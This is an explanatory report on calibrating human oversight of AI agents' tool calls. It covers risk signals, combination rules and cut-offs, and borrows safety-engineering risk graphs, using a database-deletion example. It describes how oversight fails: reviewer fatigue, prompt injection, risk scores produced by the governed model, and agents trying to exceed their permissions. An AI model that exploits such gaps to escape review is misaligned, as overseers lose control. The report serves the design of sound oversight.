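# Deciding how much human oversight an AI action needs from combined risk signals

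## The decision and its parts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools that, for example, query databases, edit files, send email or move money. Each call is an action, and someone has decided, by design or by default, how much a person is involved in it. The person may never look at the action, may check it afterwards, may have to approve it first, or may take it over entirely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to mitigate its risks. They assess its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Deciding how much oversight an action needs has three separable parts: the information about the action, the rule that combines this information, and the thresholds that turn the result into a degree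 of human involvement.

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent runs several hundred read-only queries and then proposes to delete 40,000 records that it judges inactive. There is a 2% chance that the selection is wrong. If it is wrong and nobody restores the records, the company loses 50,000 dollars. A backup exists, but nobody has tested it.

### Approving everything and approving nothing

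The first problem with checking every action is the time it takes. In the experiments in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent that analyses the inner workings of neural networks made 6,382 tool calls. At 30 seconds a call, a person would need about 53 hours to check them all. A single analysis took only 14.2 calls on average, which a person could supervise, but the agent is meant to be run many times, so the checking adds up.

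For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API and had its own model, Claude, classify them. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks the most likely explanations are that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to let the agent act more independently. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, so if a person had approved every call, more than 99% of the approvals would have been for actions that could apparently be undone.

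That effort uses up reviewers' attention as well as their time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, and every escalated action uses some of it. In the database case, a prompt for each harmless query uses attention that the reviewer will need later for the deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a reviewer who has to look at hundreds of calls may miss the one that is consequential. Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading, makes that more likely.

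Requiring no approval fails on the other 0.8% of calls, the irreversible ones, which number about 8,000 in Anthropic's sample. Many of them may have been mild, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, but the company also notes that a single error among the rarer high-risk actions can have significant consequences. Checking these actions afterward is no remedy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person receives a notification and has no control.

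These percentages are less certain than they look. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 87% and 67% are upper bounds. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and reverse. The 0.8% also depends on what counts as reversible, since a deletion with an untested backup could be classified either way.

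Anthropic concludes from its data that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. It bases this on how people change the way they supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is decent evidence that people keep watching after they stop approving each action. It is weaker evidence for safety, because an interruption doesn't prove that anyone prevented harm, and Anthropic sells the product and wants to reduce its friction. The arithmetic against requiring approval for every action still holds despite that commercial interest.

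Some actions must run freely and others must wait. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software always blocks actions on one list, always allows those on another, and requires human approval for anything on neither. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy, and adds a limit on each reviewer's load for each tier of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A drawback of the limit is that whether a given deletion gets a careful look depends partly on how many other actions are waiting.

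### Rating a system and rating an action

Most AI regulation applies to whole systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires every high-risk AI system to have oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This requirement ties oversight to the system as a whole and does not distinguish between a query and a deletion by the same agent.

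Article 14 does not apply yet, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, which lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses. An agent that tidies a customer database would probably fall outside all of these categories, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it even in 2028.

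The article does come closer to single actions in two places. Overseers must be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, but the article does not specify when they should do so. Its only rule that sets the oversight level for each decision covers remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where Union or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

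The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, starts from the action. Its companion report on agents says that people cannot approve every step of a long and complex chain of action. The last of the report's ten principles, on human oversight, therefore calls for human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". It also provides for graduated autonomy, under which approval requirements relax as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is much closer to a usable specification than Article 14, but it contains no rule, and it leaves open what happens when the three factors call for different levels of oversight. (The report's advice to companies that deploy agents replaces sensitivity with complexity.) In the customer database case, for example, an error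 is unlikely, but the loss would be considerable and nobody knows how reversible the action is.

Engineers who build these systems now mostly set oversight for each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 14 this way and calls for oversight "at the right granularity". Low-risk reads proceed with a log entry, while payments, deletions, permission changes, deployments and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the owner of the resource. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payments by agents, also treats the action as the unit. It argues that in deployment the share of work done without review results from many separate decisions, and it criticizes economic models that treat that share as a fixed property of the technology. The benchmark's automated policy denied 187 of the 25,640 calls it evaluated, and the great majority went through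 with no person involved.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run server software, gives the clearest example of how much oversight can vary for a single agent. Reads are automatic everywhere. Changes are automatic on development servers, trigger a notice on staging servers, where teams rehearse a release, and need approval in production. Deletions need approval on development and staging servers and are forbidden in production. A single overall rating for this agent would be wrong for some actions, because a rating strict enough for deletions would also require people to approve every read.

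Ratings of single actions also miss how actions combine in a sequence. Anthropic had to analyse each tool call in isolation and could not reconstruct how the calls added up, and a rule applied to one call at a time has the same limitation. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, which can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which follows a system's behaviour over many tasks and leads to retraining or redesign. The two depend on each other. For example, estimating that a deletion has a 2% chance of error requires a record of how often such selections have gone wrong before, and keeping that record is part of systemic oversight.

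### Four oversight levels

An ordered scale of four oversight levels is more exact than the term "human in the loop", which is too coarse for sorting actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that the term can refer to someone who approves a plan, confirms a payment, watches a stream of events or investigates an incident, and that these people see different information at different times.

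| Oversight level | What the person does | Nearest common term | The database deletion at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: log only | Nothing, unless something else gives a reason to open the log | Human out of the loop | The agent deletes the records and writes a log entry |
| 1: review afterwards | Checks the action once it has happened | Human on the loop, roughly | The agent deletes the records, and an employee goes through the list next morning |
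| 2: approval beforehand | Approves, changes or refuses the action before it happens | Human in the loop | The agent waits until an employee has approved the list |
| 3: a human decides and acts | Makes the decision and carries it out | None in general use | The agent hands over its list, and a database administrator decides what to delete and runs the command |

The common terms fit this scale imperfectly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. That suggests someone who watches the agent work and can stop it, whereas a level 1 review may begin hours after the damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes an intermediate arrangement in which the agent announces a medium-risk action and the user has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it. This belongs at level 1 because the action goes ahead even if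 the user misses the announcement.

Level 2 puts a human in the loop, which datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, describes as a person validating or correcting what the AI suggests before anything happens. At level 3, the agent no longer has the power to act. Many product schemes have no such level. The ban on production deletions in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* amounts to level 3 in practice, because a person must carry out any deletion that is still necessary.

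The table has no row for "human in command". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the term for people who determine the high-level functioning of the AI. In this report's terms, those are the people who choose the combination rule and its cut-offs. They can be fully in command of an agent even if all its actions run at level 0.

### Signals, rule and cut-offs

A risk signal is a rating or number that gives information about how dangerous one proposed action is. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same term for conditions that make an otherwise autonomous agent stop and ask, such as sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold. The deletion's risk signals are its probability of error (2%), its severity (50,000 dollars) and its reversibility, which depends on the backup.

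The combination rule is the function f that takes all the risk signals of an action, s₁ to sₙ, and returns an oversight level f(s₁, …, sₙ), which is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. A cut-off is the value of a signal or score at which that level changes. Many rules first combine the signals into one score and then compare it with three increasing cut-offs, so that the level equals the number of cut-offs the score has reached. Other rules, such as decision trees and lookup tables, map ratings directly to a level without a score. Their cut-offs apply earlier, when the ratings are assigned, for instance at the sum of money above which a loss is rated "high".

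Multiplication is the most familiar way to get a score. For the deletion, multiplying the 2% probability by the 50,000 dollar loss gives an expected loss of 1,000 dollars if the backup is worthless. With illustrative cut-offs of 10, 500 and 20,000 dollars, this score reaches the first two, so the deletion waits for approval at level 2. If the backup works with probability r and restoring costs nothing, the expected loss falls to 1,000 × (1 − r) dollars. At r = 90% it is 100 dollars, which lowers the level to 1, and the agent may delete first and have the result reviewed later. The level changes at r = 50%, and nobody at the company can say whether an untested backup's chance of working is above or below that.

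Other defensible rules give different results for the same facts. A rule that sends every deletion of customer data to a person returns level 2 regardless of the 2%, while a rule that lets reversible actions run freely returns level 0 as soon as someone enters "backup: yes". The results differ because of the choice of rule and how each rule handles a signal whose value is unknown, not because of any disagreement about the probability of error or the size of the loss. The easiest improvement here might be to test the backup, since neither a better rule nor a more attentive reviewer can replace that test.

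The discussion starts with the signals and their sources, then covers the rules that combine them, from the risk graphs of safety engineering and the faults of risk matrices to the AI products of 2026. It covers what human review achieves at each level before the cut-offs, because sending an action to a reviewer is useful only if the review is effective. The boundaries between levels and the gaming of signals come last, since both can cause a seemingly sound rule to fail in use.

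## The risk signals and where they come from

The database deletion involved three risk signals: probability of error, severity and reversibility. Recent proposals add how many people or assets an action exposes to risk, whether an independent check exists, and whether an outsider could have influenced what the agent read. Designers get values for these signals from a fixed label on the tool, a lookup of the affected resource, a trained classifier, a language model's rating or the record of past actions.

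### Severity and exposure

Severity measures how much harm follows if the action goes wrong. Money is the most informative scale when somebody can estimate the loss, but many proposals use only a few grades. The rating prompt in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a model two, "mild" and "severe". *FinHarness* (2026), a safety layer for financial agents, approximates severity with the tool's permission tier, a fixed label scored 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 or 0.80. It also inspects the arguments of each call, and an unusually large amount contributes 0.40.

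Exposure is who or what the action can reach. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents notice risk, separates the number of entities an action touches directly, the number of other systems or people that depend on them, and how sensitive or defenseless the target is. The deletion touches 40,000 records directly, and any billing or mailing software that reads the database depends on them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) looks up exposure from a "blast radius" between 0 and 1, which the infrastructure assigns to each resource at deployment. Each action uses up part of a fixed budget, which can stop a long series of small actions that would each look harmless alone.

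### Reversibility

Reversibility is how fully someone can restore the state that existed before an action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard description of what a financial firm's agent may do. It organizes twelve classes of action by reversibility.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policy | Not applicable |
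| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, updates to customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
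| A8 Transact within bounds | Freeze a customer's card, make a trade that can still be cancelled | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Send a wire transfer, settle a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity reports | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
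| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifying |

The classes are useful as a checklist but don't work well as a scale. A8 is partly reversible but ranks above A7, which is hard to reverse, and A12 ranks highest because it expands what the agent can do later. Deletion has no class of its own, so removing 40,000 records from the customer database would probably fall under A5, which would mark it as reversible regardless of the state of the backup.

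*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines human labels of how reversible each tool is with an automated search for ways to undo each call. A person assigns each tool that changes something to one of five tiers, from an exact inverse to an irreversible side effect outside the system. Before a call runs, the software searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it, checks any attached conditions against the current state, and gives the sequence a score between 0 and 1. Kang and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning researchers have instead trained models to estimate reversibility. In tests on simulated customer service, the check raised average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, though task reward does not measure prevented harm. The approach is still useful because it forces someone to write down how the undo is supposed to work.

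For the database, the undo is "restore from backup", and its score depends on the condition that the author attaches. If the condition is "a backup exists", the lookup confirms it and the deletion gets a high score. If the condition is "a trial restore has succeeded this month", the lookup fails and the score is zero, even though the company's facts are the same. A backup file may exist but be empty, unreadable or months old, and Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". One successful trial restore would not make recovery certain, but it would rule out the most common reasons a backup turns out to be worthless.

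Restoring a backup may not undo all of an action's effects. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, has a separate grade for actions where the software can restore the agent's own state but "the world may already have seen the effect". For example, if mailing software skips a renewal notice while records are missing, restoring the records does not send the notice. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that the effects of tools cannot be placed on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. For example, repeating a payment doubles the amount paid, whereas repeating a deletion has no further effect. They also describe how an attempted undo can do damage, as when an agent gets no confirmation of a payment and issues a refund to be safe, paying out money for a charge that never happened.

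### Probability of error, independent checks and outside influence

Probability of error, a value from 0 to 1, is probably the hardest signal to obtain. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) do not accept a model's own probability as a measure of confidence. They propose an architecture that would estimate confidence from several kinds of evidence, including the clarity of the request, the quality of the data and the results of validation, but they report no measurements.

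A past record is better evidence, provided it concerns the same kind of mistake. The 2% for the deletion should come from earlier selections of inactive customers that somebody checked. Some scoring systems track other events. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds 20 points to a 100-point risk score after a recent denial and 15 for an anomalous request rate. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a governance layer for agents, counts refused tool calls, data leaks and similar events, by default over 24 hours. These counts can reveal an agent that keeps trying to exceed its permissions, but an agent with none of these events on record can still select the wrong 40,000 customers.

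The signal for an independent check records whether another person or system can stop the action before it takes effect. It can be a yes or no, or have a few grades. Shang and colleagues found that, across 20 models, removing such a check from a scenario made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. Some of these cases may have become unsafe without any carelessness by the agent, because the same action does more harm when nothing can stop it.

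This signal can become circular. Quadri's score adds 30 points for an agent that runs without human governance and none for an agent with a human in the loop. If a company used the score to decide whether the agent needs a human, adding a human would lower the score by up to 30 points, which could make that human look unnecessary. The signal should therefore count only checks that will happen regardless of the oversight level the rule returns, such as a bank's own confirmation of a large transfer.

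Outside influence matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider attach four yes/no hints. One of them, openWorldHint, marks tools that deal with outside entities and may bring back untrusted content. The others cover whether the tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive and whether repeating the call is safe. The protocol's maintainers point out that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. Data theft becomes possible when one session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, so this signal has to describe the whole session, which a label on a single tool cannot do.

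### Fixed labels and ratings in context

*AURA-Eval* illustrates how the risk of using the same tool can depend on context. A user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In one version, the computer is running Adobe Premiere, a video editor, and in the other, it is running a monitor in an intensive care unit. A fixed label gives the shutdown tool the same risk rating in both cases. If the rating is low, the agent may switch off a patient's monitor, and if it is high, someone has to approve shutting down a computer used for video editing.

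Fixed labels are popular anyway because they take little work to assign and people can inspect them in advance. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS tells its cloud customers to sort actions by impact and reversibility and to write the classification into policy. For *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models rated tools from 1 to 5 using only their names and descriptions, and a person stepped in when the ratings differed by two levels or more. This procedure detects disagreement, but all three models could give the shutdown tool the same rating without any information about what the computer is used for.

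A lookup in an accurate inventory of machines would settle the matter. Another option is to ask a model about each tool call. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a scorer that sends an external model the tool's name, a shortened version of the arguments and some extracted features. The model returns a risk level, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason. In a test with GPT-4o, the method as a whole missed 3.93% of risky cases but wrongly flagged 36.68% of benign ones. At that rate, a company that sent every flagged call to a person would need approval for more than a third of its harmless actions.

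*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would have a scorer weigh five kinds of risk before each call:

- Action risk depends on the operation, such as reading, deleting or transferring.
- Resource risk depends on the target, such as regulated data or a financial account.
- Context risk covers influence by untrusted content.
- Delegation risk concerns the authority behind the call: whether the chain back to the user is complete, whether permissions narrow along the way, whether they have expired and whether they cross into another organization.
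- Behavioral risk covers unusual sequences, volumes, destinations or arguments.

A label can supply the first of these and a lookup can supply the second, but the other three need information about the session or its history. The list has no separate entry for reversibility or probability of error. The review warns that access decisions may come to depend on attributes "produced by the very model" they govern, which is a good reason to prefer a lookup that the agent cannot write to. It also says scores must not replace fixed prohibitions. A rule against sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval should apply no matter how low the score is.

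### Double counting

Adding points for two signals that measure the same fact counts that fact twice. The 50,000 dollar loss, for example, already reflects the number of records deleted, because it is 40,000 records at an average of 1.25 dollars each. A rule can use either the total loss or the number of records with the average loss per record, but adding points for both the total loss and the number of records counts the size of the deletion twice.

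Reversibility is also easy to count twice, because people tend to call a loss severe when they cannot undo it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sorts agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius, but its severity term already includes recoverability. A bank that used both the sorting and the severity term could penalize an untested backup twice. The 1-to-5 tool ratings in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* also include reversibility, so a system that uses them should not add a separate reversibility signal. The cleanest remedy is to define severity as the loss before any recovery, and reversibility as how much of that loss someone can restore.

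Quadri has explicit rules for overlapping signals. An agent that handles internal, confidential and medical data gets points only for the most sensitive category, but points for separate powers, such as running code and using a shell, add up. Adding those two is debatable, since a shell already lets an agent run code. The score also adds 4 points for each tool that can write and another 6 for write access, which seems to count the same fact twice. Correlation between two signals doesn't prove double counting, though. Large payments might be both costlier and more error-prone than small ones, in which case a rule would need both signals.

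### Missing values

A rule needs a value for a blank field, and zero is the easiest to program. In *FinHarness*, a signal that detects nothing contributes 0. One signal detects warning facts in what the agent has read, so it contributes 0 whether the agent checked a customer and found no problem or never checked. A separate signal partly corrects this by contributing 0.60 when the agent attempts a critical write without prior verification.

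An unknown risk signal should not count as low risk, because a blank often means that nobody has examined the tool. Counting it as low would also reward providers for leaving the field empty. NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, uses worst-case values when a vendor withholds details. Similarly, under the Model Context Protocol, applications should assume that a tool without hints may be destructive and may interact with the outside world. Quadri gives an unknown input source more risk points than a declared external one, on the grounds that a missing declaration is suspicious.

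When many labels are missing, treating every unlabeled tool as dangerous leads to many unnecessary prompts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, paired destructive tools with popular open-source applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs enforced no human approval by default. If the applications prompted for every tool not labeled safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that a filter had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools that are labeled safe, so changing how applications treat missing labels would not help.

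It therefore helps to record "unknown" as a separate value, so that someone can see what to find out. Trofimov and Novikov record the outcome of a call as confirmed, failed or unknown. Hsu and colleagues label every important field with its source: measured, derived from configuration, taken from a document, attested by an owner, or absent. "Backup: yes" would then be labeled "attested by an owner" until somebody runs a trial restore and can change the label to "measured".

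### Ordinal ratings treated as numbers

An ordinal scale only ranks its grades, so "high" is worse than "medium" by an unspecified amount. On a numerical scale such as dollars or probability, differences and ratios are meaningful, so a 2% chance of error is twice a 1% chance. Averaging ordinal grades requires assuming distances between them that nobody has measured.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how fast an agent's policy changes from 1 to 3, takes a weighted average, and proposes 2.5 as a provisional threshold for mandatory controls. An average can hide a high rating on one signal. With two equally weighted signals, an action rated 3 on one and 1 on the other gets the same score as an action rated 2 on both.

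| Numbers for low, medium and high | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

All three codings keep the grades in the same order, but A and B tie in the first, A is riskier in the second, and B is riskier in the third. The rating prompt in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* has such a tie, because a likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both score 1.

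*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) steers agents toward less dangerous tools with penalties of 0, 1 and 4 for low, medium and high risk. It argues that the exact value of 4 is unimportant as long as the order holds and the gap is wide. This is true when comparing two single actions, but the method scores whole paths, so the value determines how much reversible work the agent will do to avoid an irreversible step. Counting penalties alone, four reversible changes get the same penalty as one irreversible action, and five get a higher penalty.

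Decimal scores can have the same fault. In *POLAR*, the score for a tool with an exact inverse is a weight that its human author chose to express confidence in the label, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the undo has a 90% chance of working. If the company used 0.9 as r, the probability that the backup works, the expected loss from the deletion would be 100 dollars. That is low enough for level 1 under the illustrative cut-offs, even though nobody would have tested the backup by restoring a record.

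## Risk graphs in IEC 61508 and ISO 13849

Engineers who protect people from chemical plants and machines also have to use a few coarse ratings to decide how much protection is required. Many use a risk graph, a decision tree in which each rating selects a branch and the final branch leads to the required level. The German standard DIN V 19250 introduced the method in 1994. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* that engineers first applied it to machinery, which some people still consider its most suitable use. The process industry adopted it through IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, the version for process plants. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, has a smaller graph.

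### The IEC 61508 graph

The IEC 61508 graph gives a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades for how reliably a safety function must work. A typical safety function uses a sensor, a controller and a valve to shut off the flow when the pressure gets too high.

| SIL | Probability that the function fails when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
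| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) adds it to the standards' table because it is often easier to work with. If a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, a function with a factor of 100 reduces that to once in 1,000 years. The table's bands apply to functions that rarely have to act. For functions in constant use, such as a car's steering, the standards define the SIL by failures per hour.

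Users of the graph rate one hazardous event on four parameters, as if the planned safety function did not exist. Torres-Echeverria, in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, summarizes the example values in the American edition of IEC 61511:

- Consequence (C) is the number of people in the danger area multiplied by each person's chance of dying. C_A is a minor injury, C_B is 0.01 to 0.1 expected deaths, C_C is 0.1 to 1, and C_D is more than 1.
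- Exposure (F) is F_A if people occupy the danger area less than 10% of the time, and F_B otherwise.
- Possibility of avoidance (P) is P_A only if three conditions hold. Something must alert the operator that the safety system has failed, there must be an independent way to shut down or escape, and there must be enough time, normally more than an hour. Otherwise it is P_B.
- Demand rate (W) is how often the event would happen without the safety function. Each company scales the bands to its own tolerable risk. In the simplest case, W1 is less than once in ten years, W2 is between that and once a year, and W3 is one to ten times a year.

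The first three ratings lead to one of six rows, and the demand rate selects the column. ABB (2003), a supplier of control systems, gives the outputs:

| Row | W3 | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | a | – | – |
| X2 | SIL 1 | a | – |
| X3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | a |
| X4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| X5 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| X6 | b | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

A dash means no safety requirement, "a" means no special safety requirement, and "b" means that a single safety function is not enough.

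Suppose a vessel could rupture near two operators. The example values give a person near a rupture a vulnerability of 1, so the consequence is two expected deaths, or C_D. The operators are nearby half the time (F_B) and would get no warning (P_B). Together, these ratings lead to X6. If the vessel would rupture once in five years, the demand rate is W2 and the function needs SIL 4. A design change that reduced the rate to once in 20 years would lower the requirement to SIL 3. If the vessel would rupture more than once a year, the output would be "b", and the engineers would have to add another kind of protection or change the process. For a minor injury, they would go straight to X1 without rating exposure or avoidance.

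Most functions are rated near the bottom of the scale. Foord and colleagues describe a fairly typical offshore gas platform where 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a requirement for SIL 3 or 4 as a reason to re-examine the design of the process and its other layers of protection.

In the table of outputs, the level in row Xi and column Wj is i + j − 4, where "a" counts as 0, "b" counts as 5, and a negative result means no requirement. The rupture at X6 and W2 gives 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. Adding grades makes sense for the demand rate because each column and each SIL represents a factor of ten, so adding one grade multiplies the risk by ten. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* averages 1-to-3 ratings, but a one-point step in those ratings does not represent a fixed multiple of risk.

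The rows are harder to justify because cases with the same score can get different SILs. De Salis, in *Inclusive and integrated risk assessment, risk management and SIF definition*, assigns conventional numbers to the example graph in IEC 61508-5: 1 for one death, 0.1 for the lowest consequence, and 0.1 each for rare exposure and for a good chance of escape. At the highest demand rate, the lowest consequence scores 0.1 and gets no SIL. A possible death also scores 0.1 if people are rarely present or could probably escape, but one case gets SIL 1 and the other SIL 2. If both conditions apply, a possible death scores 0.01 and still gets SIL 1.

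De Salis calls this result "clearly ridiculous". The comparison with the lowest consequence is the weaker part of the argument because it counts a minor injury as a tenth of a death, which seems far too much. The other discrepancy doesn't depend on the number chosen for minor injuries. If rare exposure and a good chance of escape reduce the risk by the same factor, the graph assigns different SILs to equal risks. Lundteigen and Rausand report a related inconsistency, in which row X5 can represent a less severe event than row X3. The standards present these graphs as illustrations, and a company has to calibrate its own graph against the risk it will tolerate.

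### The ISO 13849-1 graph

ISO 13849-1 covers safety functions such as a light curtain that stops a press when someone reaches into it. Its risk graph gives a required performance level (PLr) from a to e, where e is the strictest. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures. Level d, for example, allows fewer than one per million hours of operation.

The designer makes three choices, each with two options, which gives eight paths. Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious, normally irreversible one, including death. Exposure is F1 if it is infrequent or short and F2 if it is frequent or long. Avoidance is P1 if a person could escape the harm under specific conditions and P2 if that is scarcely possible. In the last column, S1, F1 and P1 count as 0, and S2, F2 and P2 count as 1.

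| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | PLr | 2S + F + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | P1 | a | 0 |
| S1 | F1 | P2 | b | 1 |
| S1 | F2 | P1 | b | 1 |
| S1 | F2 | P2 | c | 2 |
| S2 | F1 | P1 | c | 2 |
| S2 | F1 | P2 | d | 3 |
| S2 | F2 | P1 | d | 3 |
| S2 | F2 | P2 | e | 4 |

The tree is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum in which severity counts as much as exposure and avoidance together. All the weights are positive, so a worse rating never lowers the result, a property called monotonicity. The weights also produce a questionable tie at level c. A press that could crush a hand, but whose operator reaches in once a month and has time to pull back, gets the same level as a machine that bruises its operator many times a day with no chance of escape.

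Whether these two machines deserve the same level depends on numbers that the graph does not contain. If frequent exposure and being unable to escape each multiply the risk by ten, the machines deserve the same level only if the serious injury is 100 times as bad as the slight one. Most people would probably say that a death is much more than 100 times as bad as a bruise, and that a lost fingertip is perhaps closer to 100 times as bad. Death and a lost fingertip are both irreversible and get S2, so no single weight for S2 can be right for both.

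The basic graph also has no parameter for the probability that the hazardous event happens. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 partly makes up for this by letting the designer lower the PLr by one level if there is a good reason to consider that probability low. The 2023 edition has replaced the 2015 edition, so a designer who wants to use this reduction should check the current wording.

IEC 62061, another standard for machine control systems, includes probability as a separate rating. According to *Risk Estimation using IEC 62061*, the designer rates severity from 1 to 4 and calculates a "class" by adding scores for frequency of exposure (2 to 5), probability of the event (1 to 5) and avoidability (1, 3 or 5). A table then converts severity and class into a SIL. The designer should start from "highly probable" and choose a lower value only if there are favorable factors, such as highly skilled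 users. Starting from the highest value is a sensible way to handle missing information, but adding the scores still allows frequent exposure to offset a low probability. Hourly exposure to a rare event adds 7 to the class (5 + 2), as does exposure less than once a year to a highly probable event (2 + 5).

### The database deletion on the graph

ISO 13849-1 is about injuries, so applying its graph to a database is only an analogy. But risk graphs for financial losses exist. Foord and colleagues say the principles of the process standards also apply to financial risks, and IEC (2016) has a section on asset loss in its guidance on IEC 61511.

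Without a backup, the deletion is costly and irreversible, so its severity is S2. Exposure is F1 because the company rarely cleans up its database. A working backup makes the loss avoidable (P1), which gives level c. If the backup fails, avoidance is P2 and the level rises to d. The graph has no option for an untested backup, so P2 is the safer choice until somebody runs a trial restore. IEC 62061 has a middle avoidance score of 3, which would suit a backup that might work.

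These results don't take the 2% chance of error into account. It could change them only through the 2015 reduction, and someone would first have to decide whether 2% counts as low. If it does, the results fall from c to b and from d to c.

A designer can also count the backup twice. The ISO graph defines a slight injury as normally reversible, so the designer might reason that a working backup makes the loss reversible and choose S1, then choose P1 because the same backup allows recovery. After a successful trial restore, the level would then fall from d to a, when it should fall only to c. Defining severity as the loss before any recovery prevents this mistake.

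### Baybutt's criticisms and revised graph

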